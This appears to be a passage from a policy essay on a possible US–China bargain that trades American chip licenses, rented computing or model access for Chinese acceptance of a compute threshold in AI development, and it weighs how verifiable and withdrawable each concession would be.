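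McGuire's stronger argument is that China has a poor record of keeping its arms control commitments, and that nobody could verify an AI agreement with it today. If he is right, Washington would be trading chips for a promise it could not check. A staged exchange would reduce the loss but would not solve this problem, because a hidden breach would not stop the next delivery.

Anthropic wants similar controls, partly for a different reason. In *2028* (2026), it argues that closing loopholes and stopping unauthorized distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In a close race, it contends, companies release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate. It expects safety talks to go best when the United States is far ahead. It cites an analysis that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia this year and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic competes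 with the Chinese companies that would lose access. A lead makes AI safer only if American companies use some of it to slow down, and a trigger could require them to do so.

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings in July, reject any trade of chips for Chinese restraint and would keep chips out of the AI talks. They want experts from both countries to compare ways of testing models and preventing misuse, and each government to act on what it learns without waiting for the other. They offer the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a possible model.

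That advice suits the present dialogue, and following it would have protected the alert channel from this autumn's chip dispute. But it doesn't suit a trigger, which requires each state to stop when it would rather continue. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that red lines might come later, after the two sides build some trust, but at the current pace of AI progress, the threshold could be crossed before then.

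Many Chinese scholars and officials, including the Fudan scholars who reviewed the May summit, see the controls as the obstacle. Chinese AI executives say a shortage of computing power holds them back, and Anthropic quotes one who called the effect of American chips "huge, really huge". But state media and some officials say the controls are futile. If so, lifting them would give China little reason to consent.

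Beijing's refusal to let in most of the H200s is better evidence than either claim. It suggests that the government values independence from American technology more than extra chips of that quality, at least for now. It may want the newest chips, or the machines to make its own. China can't yet produce high-bandwidth memory at scale and lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. Letting China buy those machines would be a far larger concession than letting it buy H200s, because China could then make its own advanced chips and Washington could withhold only spare parts and servicing.

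### What Washington could take back

If China ignored the trigger, the United States would want to withdraw the chip access it had granted. Some forms of access can be withdrawn much more fully than others.

| Form of payment | What Washington could withdraw | What China would keep | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged licenses | Chips not yet delivered | All delivered chips | Beijing limits imports |
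| Chips with location checks | Chips not yet delivered, and the rest only if they need a renewed permit to run | Delivered chips, if they run without a permit | Beijing fears hidden controls |
| Rented computing | All of it, within hours | Models it has already trained | The November rule |
| Access to American models | All of it, within hours | Answers it has saved and can train on | Opposition in Washington |

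Staged licenses are the simplest option because the licensing system already exists. But if Washington sent the 879,868 chips in four equal batches and stopped after the second, China would have about 440,000. A laboratory that had them all could perform 10²⁸ FLOP in about nine months. Washington has also been reluctant to restrict the use of chips after delivery. According to Hogan Lovells, the Commerce Department said in May that data centers that had received chips without the required license did not have to stop using them.

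A location check confirms roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. A chip that replies that fast to a server in Singapore can't be in China. One of the Senate bills on chips would have the Commerce Department track them to catch diversion. Location checks would help with a chip census, but they would not show what a chip was computing. To make it possible to withdraw delivered chips, engineers would have to design them to stop working unless a permit was regularly renewed. Beijing would probably refuse to buy such chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that the H20 chip contained tracking or shutdown functions.

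A compute trigger is easiest to enforce on rented chips. The owner of the data center controls the chips and already measures their use for billing, so it could tell from its records when a customer was near 10²⁸ FLOP and cut off service the same day. Under the November rule, Washington could license data centers to serve Chinese companies that accept outside assessors. A laboratory could still copy its trained model home before the cutoff. It would also have to trust a foreign host with its code and data, although Chinese companies have already accepted this in Southeast Asia.

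Access to models is equally quick to end, but a Chinese laboratory could use a rented American model to automate its research without building a model that crossed the threshold. The draft indicator on models that a developer uses for its own research would cover this case if it included rented models. The larger barrier is political, because Washington still limits Anthropic's Mythos 5 to approved American users, and MacCarthy and Schonander would keep access to American models off the agenda of the talks.

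The more easily Washington can withdraw a concession, the less that concession is worth to a government trying to depend less on the United States. Rare earths could balance this, because China can also stop issuing licenses for them. The United States could release chips or rented computing on the same monthly schedule as China releases rare earths, so that each side has something to lose at every stage. But a dispute over one laboratory's test score could then leave carmakers without rare earth magnets.

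The treaty could contain that risk by letting either side suspend the exchange only after the panel finds a breach, and by limiting the response to the goods in the schedule. Congress could still undo the bargain. Some senators want the power to review licenses for advanced chips going to China, and the House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. A president who offers licenses in exchange for trigger terms should therefore reach an agreement with Congress first, or Beijing will have reason to think that the Senate or his successor could cancel the offer.
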